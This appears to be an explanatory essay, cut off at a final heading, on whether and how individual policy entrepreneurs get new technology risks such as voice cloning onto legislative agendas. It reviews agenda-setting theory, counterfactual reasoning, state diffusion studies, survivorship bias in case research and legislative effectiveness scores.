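# How individual policy entrepreneurs put new technology risks on legislative agendas

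## How a new technology risk reaches a legislature

A policy entrepreneur is a person who invests time, reputation or money to get a particular policy adopted, though it may be adopted only later or never. The political scientist John Kingdon popularized the term in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, and *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, a recent book from Cambridge University Press, traces scholarly interest in policy entrepreneurs back to it. They include legislators, officials, lobbyists, academics, bereaved parents and rich people with a cause.

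Policy entrepreneurs may matter more when a technology is new, because few legislators understand the subject, the parties have not yet taken sides, and it is often unclear which committee should deal with it. A member who learns the subject can become the person colleagues ask about it. But a dozen members could just as easily have read the same newspaper story in the same week, and the law would have looked much the same without the one who happened to file a bill first. Anyone who claims that a particular person put an issue on the agenda has to distinguish between these two situations.

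A bill's author is the legislator who introduces it and carries it by finding allies, negotiating amendments and asking colleagues for votes. Many US sources call this person the sponsor, but in California a sponsor is an organisation or person outside the legislature that brings a bill to an author, often already drafted. The phrase "outside sponsor" avoids confusion between the two. The legislative agenda is the set of problems and bills that a legislature gives hearings, debate or votes, and it is far smaller than the set of bills that members introduce. Members of the US Congress introduce more than ten thousand bills in each two-year term, and most never get a hearing.

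### From a named problem to a signature

Suppose a US state senator learns that cheap software can copy anyone's voice from a few seconds of recording, and that scammers use it to call people's grandparents. At first this is only a condition, an unpleasant fact. It becomes a political problem when somebody, perhaps the senator, a consumer group or a newspaper, persuades others that government ought to act on it.

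Next, the senator's staff and the legislature's lawyers draft a bill, or an outside sponsor provides the text. The senator then introduces it. In most American legislatures, a member needs nobody's permission to file a bill, so introduction alone is weak evidence of influence.

After a bill is introduced, the chamber's leaders refer it to a committee, and leaders who dislike it can choose an unfriendly one. In Congress and in many states, the committee's chair can stop the bill by never scheduling a hearing. If there is a hearing, the members can vote the bill down or amend it until little remains. A bill that costs money often goes to a second committee that oversees spending, which can also hold it back. The majority party's leaders then decide whether the full chamber will take it up. On the floor a majority can reject it, and in the US Senate forty-one of the hundred members can block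 most bills, because ending debate takes sixty votes. The second chamber goes through the same steps with its own chairs and leaders, and both chambers must agree on a single text. The governor (for a federal bill, the president) can then veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber in Congress and a similarly large majority in most states. Even after a state bill is signed into law, a court may strike it down, or Congress may override it with a federal law on the same matter (preemption).

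In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the sequence is similar, but different people can stop the bill. Ministers introduce most of the bills that become law, and the government controls most of the chamber's time. A member who is not a minister can introduce a private member's bill, but if the government objects, it can usually vote the bill down or let it run out of time. The monarch's assent is a formality.

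A committee chair, a floor leader or a governor can often stop a bill alone, but its author depends on other people's decisions to pass it. Individual power is therefore easiest to see when someone blocks a bill. An author who also holds one of these positions can exert influence directly, and admirers may then credit the author's persistence for results that came from the position.

### Kingdon's streams

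Kingdon wanted to know why the US federal government took up some health and transport questions and not others. His answer describes three streams that run side by side and mostly apart. In the problem stream, people argue about which conditions deserve action, using statistics, complaints about existing programmes and focusing events (sudden, visible events such as scandals or accidents). In the policy stream, officials, academics and advocates work on solutions, often for years before anyone in power asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, public mood and interest-group pressure. Major change becomes possible in a policy window, a short period when attention, an available solution and political will coincide. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the framework as an account of policymaking when there is more than one way to think about the same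 problem. A new technology usually creates that situation. Voice cloning, for example, can be treated as a question of fraud, privacy, free speech or keeping a young industry at home.

Legislators' attention moves on too fast for them to notice a problem first and look for a remedy afterwards, as *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) explains. A workable proposal can take years or decades to "soften", Kingdon's word for the process in which specialists and interest groups criticise it, revise it and slowly get used to it. When a window of opportunity opens, only a proposal that already exists can go through, so the entrepreneur does most of the work beforehand. That work consists of telling a story that makes legislators see the problem in one particular way, keeping a feasible bill ready, and noticing when they have a motive to adopt it. Cairney compares the decision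 to a space launch, which the controllers abort unless every condition is right, including some, such as the weather, that nobody controls.

Early US federal policy on artificial intelligence shows what can happen when a problem gets attention without a solution. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded 63 strategy documents that the federal government collected between 2016 and 2020. Ethical concerns appeared almost everywhere in the general statements but often did not lead to specific proposals. Most of the concrete recommendations concerned older aims of technology policy, such as research funding, access to data and a larger skilled workforce. Schiff suggests, as a preliminary explanation, that many of the ethical aims lacked a remedy that was technically feasible or that fitted prevailing American values. If so, there was room for a policy entrepreneur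 who could turn ethical concerns into specific legislative provisions.

Signé's (2026) review of the field, *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, reports Birkland's finding that focusing events such as disasters do not automatically open policy windows. The effect depends on how clear the cause and the harm are, and on whether organised groups are ready to use the event. Windows are also often predictable. Cairney cites a quantitative study of Canadian politics by Howlett, who found that elections were the most frequent source of windows, and an entrepreneur can plan for an election.

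Once an issue is on the agenda, a proposal still has to pass. Signé describes a refinement by Herweg and colleagues, who separate an agenda window, in which a problem and a solution are joined in a proposal, from a decision window, in which the proposal needs votes, and vetoes and party numbers matter. Øvald adds that different people, coalition builders and bargainers, tend to matter at that stage, and that they often inherit a loose commitment rather than a finished proposal. A legislator who is very good at getting voice cloning into the news and into a hearing may therefore be of little help when the proposal is short of votes.

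Kingdon gave individual entrepreneurs limited credit. Capano and Galanti (2017), in *Agency as a functional pattern*, quote his view that the window opens because of "factors beyond the realm of the individual entrepreneur", who then takes advantage of it. He likened entrepreneurs in Washington to surfers waiting for the big wave. Cairney accepts the comparison for large systems but thinks it understates what entrepreneurs can do in small ones, where they can sometimes be more like Poseidon and move the water. The examples are a $100,000 emergency-management policy in a Canadian municipality, health reform inside London, and the London mayor's road congestion charge. In each case, one person could plausibly work on the problem, the solution and the politics at once. Cairney calls the research on this point patchy and the cases hard to compare, but it gives a reason to expect more from one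 person in a city or a state than in Congress.

### Images and venues

Kingdon's streams explain a moment of change better than the decades of calm before and after it. Baumgartner and Jones set out to explain both in *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), an outline of their later book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They began with technology. In 1955 Americans believed that nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter", but twenty years later they were just as sure that it was dangerous. Over about the same period, pesticides went from the promised end of malaria to a suspected cause of cancer.

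While enthusiasm for a technology is high, the industry and officials who share its hopes build institutions that suit them. Baumgartner and Jones call the result a policy monopoly. It depends on a favourable public image of the technology and on control of the venue, meaning the institution that decides the issue, such as a city council, a state legislature, a ballot, a court or a parliament. A policy monopoly can last for decades, but it can collapse quickly once the public image worsens and another institution takes an interest.

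In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones write that negative feedback keeps policy roughly stable most of the time, because a push from one side brings a counter-push from the other. Occasionally the feedback is positive, and each change makes the next one more likely. They give two reasons for this. People, including politicians, copy one another. People can also attend to only a few aspects of a complicated question at a time, so they may switch sides when a different aspect becomes prominent, even if their values haven't changed.

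Policy entrepreneurs who make no progress at one institution can try another, a tactic called venue shopping. Baumgartner and Jones treat the American federal system as a set of linked venues. They write that most of the action that led to the tobacco industry's enormous legal settlement came from new legal theories that the attorney general of Mississippi promoted and others then copied. When states or countries copy or adapt a law in this way, political scientists call it diffusion. Whoever writes the first law may therefore have most of their effect in other jurisdictions.

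Moving an issue to another institution takes more energy than most people have. Cairney described how campaigners for a Scottish smoking ban turned a question of workplace safety, which belonged to Westminster, into one of public health, which belonged to the Scottish Parliament. Cairney thought many such shifts might follow but did not see another in the next ten years. If seemingly random events can set off a cascade, as Baumgartner and Jones argue, it is also hard to know how much credit to give the person involved at the start, who may have been skilful or only early.

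### Wilson's entrepreneurial politics

Neither of these theories explains much about who will fight whom. For that, scholars of regulation often turn to James Q. Wilson, who in the late 1970s sent students out to study how government agencies actually made and enforced rules. The resulting book, *The Politics of Regulation*, was published in 1980. According to Contemporary Thinkers' page on the book, Wilson thought economists were wrong to see agencies chiefly as captives of the industries they regulate. In the concluding chapter, he sorted policies by whether the costs fall on a few or on many, and whether the benefits do. Those affected have a strong reason to organise when a cost or benefit falls on a few, but hardly anyone does when it is spread thinly over many. The result is four kinds of politics, shown here with examples from a Stanford teaching page, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

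| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing tax loopholes) |
| **Many pay** | Client politics (river and harbour works) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

Laws against the risks of a new technology often impose costs on the handful of firms that make or sell it. These firms know who they are, can estimate what compliance would cost, and employ the people who understand the technology best, so legislators need their help even to write the rules. The benefits go to people whom the technology would otherwise have harmed. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter of a political-analysis textbook from Princeton, gives the example of gun violence, whose future victims cannot organise because they do not yet know who they are. With a new technology, there may not even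 be past victims to recruit. The years of enthusiasm that Baumgartner and Jones describe give these firms a further advantage, and firms can also be policy entrepreneurs themselves. Signé cites work by Khanal and colleagues, who call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they promote problems, solutions and political support all at once.

Laws of this kind usually do not pass, according to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*. The exceptions tend to need somebody willing to spend long hours organising people who are not yet organised, the "entrepreneur" in Wilson's label. Before the 1980s, people with rare diseases had no drugs because there were too few of them to make a market. Representative Henry Waxman was among those who helped them become an organised group, and Congress then passed subsidies for "orphan drugs". Another method is to find allies who gain something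 definite. The tax reform of 1986 closed dozens of loopholes together and used the prospect of lower rates to win over taxpayers who would benefit at once. A shocking event can also create public pressure for a while, but opponents typically try to delay by saying that nobody should legislate in the heat of the moment and that the matter needs more study. This tactic works particularly well when the technology is new, because the argument is then often true.

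The textbook chapter also criticises Wilson's scheme on the grounds that costs and benefits are not fixed before the politics starts. Legislators can write a bill to spread its costs or concentrate its benefits, so the chapter sorts issues by which side has organised. Under either scheme, many technology risks fall outside the entrepreneurial cell. Parents of harmed children may form an effective lobby. Firms may fight other firms, as cable and satellite companies do over telecommunications. Defence against asteroids has no real opponents and no organised supporters, and the chapter classes it as majoritarian politics, although the survival of the species might be at stake. Issues can also move between cells, and a large part of an entrepreneur's role is to move them from the entrepreneurial cell to the interest-group cell.

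Readers of case histories can easily give too much credit to an entrepreneur's determination. If Wilson is right that laws in this cell need an entrepreneur, every law that passed will have had a determined person behind it, but many of the bills that failed had one too. *Policy entrepreneurs and agenda setting* (2025), a handbook chapter broadly favourable to the concept, concedes that some policy changes happen without entrepreneurs.

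### Why it might not matter who carries the bill

In the sceptical view, a bill's fate depends on what political scientists call the pivotal voter, the member whose support gives it enough votes to pass. If a bill to regulate voice cloning needs sixty votes in the US Senate, the pivotal voter is the senator who ranks sixtieth out of a hundred in support for regulation. If that senator would accept a rule that sellers must label cloned voices, but not a rule that they must obtain a licence, licensing will fail whoever proposes it. The bill's sponsor, who is probably among the ten keenest senators, does not decide the outcome. A president with a veto adds another pivot, and so does each chamber.

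Parties narrow the range further. Majority leaders have little reason to schedule a bill that splits their own members, and on many questions members vote with their party regardless of personal appeals from the bill's author. On this view, what a legislature does about a technology depends mainly on who won the last election.

Individual legislators are also replaceable. They want to be known for something, so many would gladly take on an issue that is in the news, and an outside sponsor turned down by one can offer the same draft to another. When a policy window is open, someone will use it, so the persistence that historians later find in that person may not explain why the issue reached the agenda.

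A good deal of theory supports this position. Baumgartner and Jones summarise several models of Congress in which a committee can move policy towards what it wants, but only as far as the whole chamber will accept. Although their own interest is in sudden change, they grant that such models describe most cases most of the time.

The same models also leave room for individual influence. In Keith Krehbiel's 1991 version, the chamber lets specialists shape policy because they have taken the trouble to acquire expertise, as long as they do not stray too far from what the chamber wants. Expertise about a new technology is scarce, so a member who has it may enjoy wide latitude. A deeper difficulty is that senators can be lined up by their views only once it is clear what the bill is about. Treating a bill as a measure against fraud on the elderly would produce a different order, with a different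 senator in sixtieth place, than treating it as government control of speech. The counting argument takes the subject of the bill as given, but an entrepreneur's main work may be to change what the bill is understood to be about. Theory cannot settle how far one person can do so against opponents who are trying to do the same.

Whether a policy entrepreneur can be replaced depends on how many other people would raise the same issue. There may be twenty after a widely reported scandal, but there may be none for a technical risk that has not yet hurt anyone.

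### What "making a difference" means

Much of the disagreement comes from running together four things that a person might change:

- whether the legislature takes the issue up at all;
- when it does so;
- what the bill contains;
- whether the bill passes.

The case for doubting that individuals matter is strongest for a bill's passage, which pivotal voters and parties decide. A senator could have no effect on whether a state eventually regulates voice cloning, but still bring the first hearing forward by a year and be the only reason the law lets victims sue.

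For any of the four, the person's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person. In terms of probability:

**Counterfactual effect = P(outcome with the person) − P(outcome without the person)**

In a hypothetical case, a voice-cloning bill has a 10% chance of passing in the next two years without a particular senator's involvement and a 25% chance with it, so the senator's effect is 15 percentage points. If the bill passes, it will look like the senator's achievement, though in two out of five such cases (10 out of 25) it would have passed anyway. If it fails, which is three times as likely, the senator will seem to have had no effect, despite having raised its chances by the same 15 points.

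The senator has less effect on whether the law ever passes if a rival will carry the same bill two years later, should there still be no law. If the rival has an 80% chance of success, the chance that the state ends up with the law is 85% with the senator (25% plus 80% of the remaining 75%) and 82% without (10% plus 80% of the remaining 90%), so the senator's effect shrinks from 15 points to 3. If the rival were certain to succeed, the senator would affect only when the law passed. A 15-point better chance of having the law two years sooner would bring it forward by a little under four months on average. Four months may matter a great deal for a technology whose harm is spreading fast or cannot be undone.

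The sum is correct only if the first attempt does not change the rival's chances, and it may change them. In Kingdon's account, a failed bill can make the legislature more receptive to the next one. An author whom half the chamber detests could make it less receptive, and then the effect is negative. The word "without" can mean either that the senator sits in the chamber but works on something else or that another person holds the seat, and the two comparisons can give different answers.

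Nobody can observe the same bill both with and without its author. Researchers can work around this for large groups by comparing many bills, or by finding lotteries and deaths that remove legislators by chance. For a single law, they usually have only a narrative account. Capano and Galanti complain that such accounts tend to say that a certain person did something "and then this happened". Three checks make it harder to write such an account carelessly.

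Similar bills from other members, in the same legislature or elsewhere, suggest that someone else could have raised the issue without the entrepreneur. Bills introduced after the entrepreneur began work may be copies, in which case they are evidence of the entrepreneur's influence. Several years without any such bills before the entrepreneur arrived are better evidence of influence than later tributes.

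If hearings on a technology begin three weeks after a scandal, the scandal probably explains their timing, but not why a particular bill was ready. A policy entrepreneur who had drafted the bill before the scandal may still deserve credit for what the law contains, and has a stronger claim than one who started drafting afterward.

The text of a law can show whether a particular person shaped it. The strongest evidence is a definition, threshold or penalty that the person proposed early, that others resisted or would not have thought of, and that survived into the final law. Drafts and amendments often settle this better than interviews do. A clause that appears word for word in an outside sponsor's model bill points to the sponsor instead. If a bill lost all its distinctive clauses before it reached the governor, its author may have influenced the agenda but had very little effect on the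 rule that people must now obey.

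## Surveys of states and reviews of published cases

Comparing many states can come closer to showing what a policy entrepreneur changed than the history of a single law can, provided the comparison includes states where nobody pushed for the policy and states where it failed. In *Policy entrepreneurs and the diffusion of innovation* (1997), the political scientist Michael Mintrom made such a comparison for school choice, which lets parents send a child to a school other than the one the authorities assign, often with public funding moving to the chosen school. School choice is not a technology issue, but American states set most of their own school policy, so Mintrom could compare how 48 legislatures responded to the same idea from 1987 to 1992.

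### School choice in 48 states

Mintrom sent a questionnaire to members of the education policy elite in each state and identified policy entrepreneurs advocating school choice in 26 states. The other 22 states served as a comparison.

The next step was event history analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Each observation is one state in one year. Among the states that have not yet adopted a law, some adopt it that year and most do not, and statisticians call the chance of adopting the hazard. A state that adopts in the fourth year supplies four observations and then drops out. One that never adopts supplies all six, so 48 states can supply up to 288. A regression then estimates how the hazard, *h*, varies with the features of each state. In one common form:

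**log[h / (1 − h)] = a + b × (entrepreneur present) + effects of other features**

If *b* is above zero, states with an entrepreneur have a higher yearly chance of adopting than otherwise similar states without one. Suppose the yearly chance is 3% without an entrepreneur and 6% with one, which makes *b* about 0.7. The chance of adopting within six years is then 17% without an entrepreneur and 31% with one. The method also counts a state's years of inaction as evidence, which a study of only the states that passed a law would leave out.

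Mintrom looked separately at whether legislatures considered school choice and whether they approved it. The presence and actions of entrepreneurs raised the probability of both, and the effects were statistically significant after controls for rival explanations. This means chance alone would be unlikely to produce the pattern, but the effects could still be small.

Wikisum's *Mintrom*, a set of notes by anonymous graduate students, is a weak source but contains two good objections. The first is that entrepreneurs may emerge where the government already seems receptive. A hypothetical example in which entrepreneurs have no effect shows how much this could matter. Half of the 48 states are receptive to school choice. Half of the receptive states consider it, but only a sixth of the others do. Entrepreneurs work in 20 of the 24 receptive states and 6 of the 24 others. School choice is then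 considered in 11 of the 26 states with an entrepreneur (42%) and 5 of the 22 without one (23%), so entrepreneurs appear to nearly double the chance of consideration despite having no effect. Mintrom's controls, which Wikisum describes as covering the internal characteristics of states and the spread of policy between them, remove this error only to the extent that they capture receptiveness.

The second objection is that people remember winners better than losers, so a survey respondent may name the campaigner whose bill passed and forget the one whose bill died in committee. Mintrom would then have recorded some states with failed entrepreneurs as having none, which would make entrepreneurs look more effective than they are.

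Mintrom and Vergari (1998), in *Policy Networks And Innovation Diffusion*, extended the school-choice work by asking which entrepreneurs succeeded. Those more involved in policy networks were significantly more likely to achieve their legislative goals. This result is harder to explain by memory alone, but the problem of receptiveness remains, since more people will return a campaigner's calls when the idea is gaining support.

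School choice also differs from a new technology risk in that its remedy was already familiar, which probably makes the entrepreneurs look more effective than they would be with a new risk. The economist Milton Friedman had proposed school vouchers in 1955, so by 1987 people had had three decades to get used to the idea, a process Kingdon calls "softening up". The entrepreneurs in Mintrom's survey were promoting a policy that had already been worked out, while a legislator who wants to regulate a two-year-old technology may have to devise the policy as well.

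### Who appears in the published cases

Most research on policy entrepreneurs consists of case studies, and several teams have tried to combine their findings. Frisch Aviram, Cohen and Beeri reviewed 229 articles published between 1984 and 2017 for *Wind(ow) of Change* (2020). Edri-Peer, Silveira and colleagues reprint the totals in *Policy entrepreneurship on the street-level* (2023). Environmental policy was the largest field, with 55 articles, followed by education with 31 and health with 29. Only seven dealt with technology. About half of the entrepreneurs worked in the public sector, about a tenth in the non-profit sector and 7% in private firms. The entrepreneur was an individual in 38% of the articles, a group in 30%, and both in the rest.

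A later review covered only officials below the national level and found even fewer people in a role like that of a bill's author. It drew on 64 articles, selected from 8,835 search results, that describe 98 cases, a third of them in China. Of the entrepreneurs, 47% were career civil servants, 44% were mayors, agency heads and other executives, and 7% were researchers, auditors and similar staff. That leaves roughly 2% for elected legislators, although the review was meant to include them. Claims about what a determined state senator can do that cite this literature therefore rest mainly on evidence about bureaucrats.

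The same few strategies recur across the reviews. In the subnational cases, 84% of entrepreneurs built teams or coalitions. About half practised what the reviewers call spotlighting, a kind of problem framing that stresses a proposal's merits and ties it to other people's interests. Nearly half took the issue to a higher level of government. Some entrepreneurs also set out to prove that a policy works, usually with a pilot project, a strategy Mintrom and Norman called "leading by example" in 2009. More than half of the cases that used it were Chinese. This strategy may be hard to apply to technology risks, because a legislator who hopes to prevent a harm that has not yet happened has little to demonstrate.

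The work is also slow. Of the subnational cases, 31% took three to five years to produce a result and another 33% took six years or more. During that time, the technology can change greatly and legislators can lose their seats.

### Selection on success

Edri-Peer and colleagues also reviewed 15 articles about teachers, social workers and other frontline staff who try to change the policies they carry out. All 15 described networking inside government. This doesn't establish that networking leads to success, because unsuccessful entrepreneurs may all network too.

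Suppose 100 people each campaign for a law and ten succeed. A researcher interviews the ten and learns that nine built a coalition and one worked alone. The table shows two possibilities for the 90 who failed, whom the researcher never sees. Either possibility fits the interviews.

| Hypothetical case | Campaigners | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalitions make no difference | 90 with a coalition | 9 | 81 | 10% |
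| | 10 without | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Coalition builders do far better | 54 with a coalition | 9 | 45 | 17% |
| | 46 without | 1 | 45 | 2% |

Coalitions are merely common in the first case, but in the second, people who build them succeed almost eight times as often as people who don't. The ten interviews are identical in both cases, and interviewing more winners would not help, so researchers can tell the cases apart only by studying the failures.

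The same error can affect the idea of the policy entrepreneur itself, since many failed bills also had determined people behind them. The subnational reviewers say that the field suffers from significant "survivor bias" because most studies document successes. They tried to find failures, but 78% of their 98 cases achieved the desired change and only 20% did not, and campaigns in general surely fail far more often than that.

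Still, one case in five failed, which allows some comparison with the successes. Teamwork had a correlation of 0.25 with successful change, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.32, for "anchor work", which means securing a policy through regulations, rules and daily practice. The second figure is partly circular, because a policy generally has to be adopted before an official can write it into the rules. The figure for teamwork is more informative, though promising proposals also attract teammates.

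Gwen Arnold, a political scientist, compared innovations in wetland policy in two US states. In one, the entrepreneurs chose capable successors before leaving their posts, and the reform survived. In the other, the successor could not hold the coalition together and the innovation ended. A Chinese official privatised essential public services in his city, but the controversial reforms did not outlast his time in office. Both failures suggest that individuals matter, because their departure changed the result, but they concern keeping a policy in place rather than getting a legislature to adopt one.

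The subnational reviewers included failures, but they accepted a case only if they could identify an entrepreneur's role in it, so they had no cases without an entrepreneur. Their data can suggest which entrepreneurs do better, but not how much better a proposal does with an entrepreneur than with none. To measure that, researchers have to start with all the places that might have acted, as Mintrom did.

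Petridou and Mintrom (2021), in *A Research Agenda for the Study of Policy Entrepreneurs*, set out five tasks for the field, three of which bear on this problem. One is to distinguish policy entrepreneurs from other actors, which would make it harder to apply the label afterwards to whoever won. Another is to find out what circumstances encourage entrepreneurs to emerge. Researchers could then compare places equally likely to produce one, to address the objection that entrepreneurs go where they are welcome. The third is to measure entrepreneurs' impact better. The other two tasks are to specify their strategies further and to identify when entrepreneurs prompt widespread change.

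Arnold (2021), in *Does Entrepreneurship Work?*, observes that people often credit entrepreneurs with major policy changes but that few researchers have tested the claim on large samples. Arnold has tried to supply some of the missing evidence by studying New York, where hundreds of localities passed policies against fracking, a contested method of extracting gas by forcing fluid into rock at high pressure. *Understanding Local Fracking Regulation* combines a survey of municipalities with an archive of the policy actions they took between 2008 and 2012. Because hundreds of small governments faced the same technology under the same state law, a researcher can compare places that acted with neighbours that did not.

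A related analysis used local newspapers to map the connections between people in these disputes. Opponents of fracking appeared more successful when they had many connections and when they linked newcomers to the rest of the local network. Supporters did better when they had ties to key decision makers. Having more sympathetic partners helped both sides. Because the researchers included people who defended the technology, they could see entrepreneurs working against each other, which histories of successful reforms seldom show. However, newspapers write more about campaigns that are making progress, so some of the connections may be a result of success.

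### Getting considered and getting passed

Edri-Peer and colleagues write that policy entrepreneurs take part in every stage of policymaking but usually have most influence in the first two, agenda setting and policy formulation. They follow *Wind(ow) of Change* in sorting twenty entrepreneurial strategies by stage. The adoption stage has none, because the scheme treats adoption as a decision policymakers make after the entrepreneur's work is done. That may be reasonable for a social worker petitioning a city council, but it leaves out much of what a bill's author does, such as trading amendments for votes. These reviews therefore offer very little evidence on whether a skilled author can pass a bill that a less skilled one would have lost.

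Mintrom did find an effect on approval. But a legislature cannot approve what it never considers, so an entrepreneur who affects only the agenda will also raise the number of laws. Suppose an entrepreneur doubles the chance that a state considers school choice, from 20% to 40%, and a quarter of the states that consider it approve it, with or without an entrepreneur. The chance of a law then rises from 5% to 10% without the entrepreneur changing any votes. A sceptic who believes that pivotal voters and parties decide every bill could accept that result. To show that entrepreneurs also win votes, a researcher would have to compare only states whose legislatures had already taken up the idea, and test whether those with an entrepreneur approved it more often.

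The claim that entrepreneurs help an issue get considered therefore has stronger support, but that support relies heavily on a single education policy and on controls that may have missed how welcome the idea already was. These reviews contain even less evidence on new technologies, which are the subject of only seven of the 229 articles.

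## What bill records show about effective legislators

Published case studies of policy entrepreneurs cover almost no elected legislators, but legislatures record every bill, its author and how far it got. These records include members whose bills all failed, so researchers who use them avoid the survivorship bias of the case studies and can compare thousands of legislators.

### How the score works

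The usual measure is the legislative effectiveness score, which compares members of the same chamber over a two-year term. The political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman created it for the US House of Representatives in 2014 and extended it to senators in *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Senate* (2018).

The score follows each bill through five stages: introduction, action in committee (such as a hearing), action beyond committee (such as a floor debate), passage by the author's own chamber, and enactment. A commemorative bill, such as one that names a post office, is worth 1 point at every stage it reaches. A substantive bill is worth 5 points, and a substantive bill that is also significant is worth 10. For each stage, one adds up the points of the legislator's bills that got that far and divides by the points of all the chamber's bills that did. With *N* members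 in the chamber, the formula is:

**Score = (N / 5) × (share introduced + share with action in committee + share with action beyond committee + share passed by the chamber + share enacted)**

Multiplying by N / 5 makes the average score in every chamber 1. Few bills become law, so each one that does is a large share of the last total and raises its author's score substantially.

Suppose a state senate has 40 members, and one of them authors three bills. The first names a bridge and becomes law. The second, on the price of hearing aids, never gets a hearing. The third, a significant bill against voice cloning, passes the senate and dies in the other chamber.

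| Stage | Senator's points | Whole senate's points | Senator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 | 1,600 | 1.0% |
| Action in committee | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1,100 | 1.0% |
| Action beyond committee | 1 + 10 = 11 | 550 | 2.0% |
| Passed the senate | 1 + 10 = 11 | 440 | 2.5% |
| Became law | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |

The shares add up to 7%, and multiplying by 40 / 5 gives a score of 0.56. If the voice-cloning bill had also become law, the senator would have had 11 of 210 points at the last stage and a score of 0.94. The senator might have done the same work in both cases, and a committee chair in the other chamber or the governor might have made the difference.

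Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Legislative Effectiveness in the American States*, calculated 80,344 of these scores from about 1.8 million bills. The scores cover 97 state chambers between 1987 and 2018, with nearly complete coverage from 2003 onward. Kansas is missing because its legislators seldom put their names on bills. In North Carolina, where a research centre used to rank legislators' effectiveness by survey, the scores account for about half of the variation in the rankings. Some of the remaining variation may be due to party leaders who get things done through other people's bills.

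In the state data, a bill counts as significant if a prominent newspaper mentioned it. A legislator who is good at publicity can therefore double their bill's points without moving it closer to becoming law.

### Position and person

A legislator's position strongly influences the score. The table shows how much higher committee chairs and majority-party members score than otherwise similar colleagues, and how much of the variation in scores the full set of legislator characteristics in the study explains.

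| | State legislatures | US House | US Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee chair | +0.51 | +3.12 | +1.09 |
| Majority party | +0.37 | +0.47 | +0.41 |
| Variation explained | 13% | 42% | 41% |

In the states, each additional term is associated with a score only 0.03 higher, so a legislator would need about sixteen terms to match a chair's advantage. Most of the gain seems to come in the first three terms. State legislators with views near the middle of the chamber also score higher than those further out, as one would expect if pivotal voters decide which bills pass.

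The majority's advantage is greater when the parties are far apart and when control of the chamber is insecure. In 2017–18, Republicans held Colorado's senate by one seat and Arkansas's by 26 seats to 9. Bucchianeri and colleagues' model predicts that this difference alone would make the gap between the parties' scores 0.24 points wider in Colorado. A minority-party member with a good bill on a new technology therefore probably has worse prospects in a closely divided chamber, where the majority has more reason to deny opponents a success.

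Position, party and the other measured characteristics leave 87% of the variation in state legislators' scores unexplained, and nearly 60% in Congress. This unexplained variation includes personal ability, but also luck, the choice of easy or hard subjects, the quality of a member's staff, and coding errors.

Some evidence suggests that a legislator's effectiveness comes partly from the person. State legislators who score well in one term tend to score well in the next, even when the other party has taken over the chamber in between. In Congress, Volden and Wiseman found that among senators who had served in the House, each extra point in their average House score went with 0.14 more points in the Senate. New senators give up their House committee posts, so something else must carry over, perhaps skill, ambition or a useful reputation. The 0.14-point difference is modest, since chairing a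 Senate committee is worth almost eight times as much.

Effort probably matters too. Senators who have decided to retire score 0.16 points lower than comparable colleagues, though other members may also have less reason to do favours for someone who is leaving.

### Legislators who bring their own subjects

Effectiveness scores don't show whether a legislature would have taken up a subject without a particular member. Studies of what members choose to work on come closer to answering that. *What Happens When Insurers Make the Insurance Laws?* (Hansen, Carnes and Gray, 2018) looked at legislators in 30 states who worked in insurance or had done so before taking office. Like bills on new technology, insurance bills are technical and most voters ignore them, so the work tends to fall to members who already know the subject.

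Insurers held 2.56% of the seats on average but were the primary sponsors of 6.3% of the 3,706 insurance bills introduced in 2011–12, about two and a half times their share of seats. Including bills that an insurer only cosponsored, or that came from a committee with an insurer on it, raises the figure to 13.1%. This broader count exaggerates their role, partly because a bill with ten cosponsors has ten chances to include an insurer.

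Insurers in the legislature may also have kept bills off the agenda. With a full set of controls, Hansen and colleagues estimate that a legislature in which 5% of members are insurers considers 472 fewer insurance bills and amendments than one with none. The average is 516. With fewer controls, the estimate falls to 118 and is no longer statistically significant, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Its direction fits the idea that an industry benefits from sympathetic legislators who discourage new rules.

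Insurers had less visible influence on what the bills said. Of the bills they backed, 48.8% favoured the industry, compared with 41.7% of other members' bills. After controls for the main sponsor's party, district and other characteristics, the gap shrank to about three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Members' backgrounds therefore seem to affect which subjects they take up more than which side they take. Even so, other members may have taken up the same subjects if the insurers had not been there.

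Some members become specialists after they arrive. Paschall (2018) used the bills that members introduced from 1989 to 2008 to identify "policy wonks" in *Legislative Commitment in Congress*. These members write many bills, concentrate on a few subjects and return to them in successive Congresses. This commitment was associated with later career advancement and legislative success, but also with members' institutional positions and the kind of district they represented, so specialisation may partly result from having the right committee seat. One of Paschall's examples is Pete Stark, a California Democrat who chaired a health subcommittee for ten years but never fully achieved the larger government role in health care that he wanted.

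Persistence is easiest to study when legislators introduce much the same bill every year. Ricknell (2021), in *Same Procedure as Last Year?*, examined death penalty bills in 38 states from 1999 to 2018. Successful abolition bills had usually failed several times before. Ricknell argues that individual legislators contributed significantly to growing support for restricting or ending the death penalty through their persistence and cooperation across party lines. The number of bills is weak evidence that they built this support, because a member can file a repeal bill every year without persuading anyone.

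*Despite decline in support, new legislation is being enacted* (2022), a Linnaeus University press release on Ricknell's doctoral thesis, reports that long-committed legislators helped reduce the use of the death penalty in some cases. Ricknell also cites Wozniak's comparison of repeal campaigns in New Jersey and Maryland, which found that entrepreneurs inside the legislature were particularly important in New Jersey. New Jersey abolished the death penalty in 2007 and Maryland did so in 2013, so New Jersey's entrepreneurs may mainly have affected the timing.

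Sponsors of failed bills often tell supporters that the bill got further than last year, which will help next time. Kingdon's idea of softening up gives a reason to believe them. But Farmer (2021) observed in *Oklahoma Politics* that nobody had tested the claim or had a measure of a bill's progress that worked across states and years.

### Whom legislators follow

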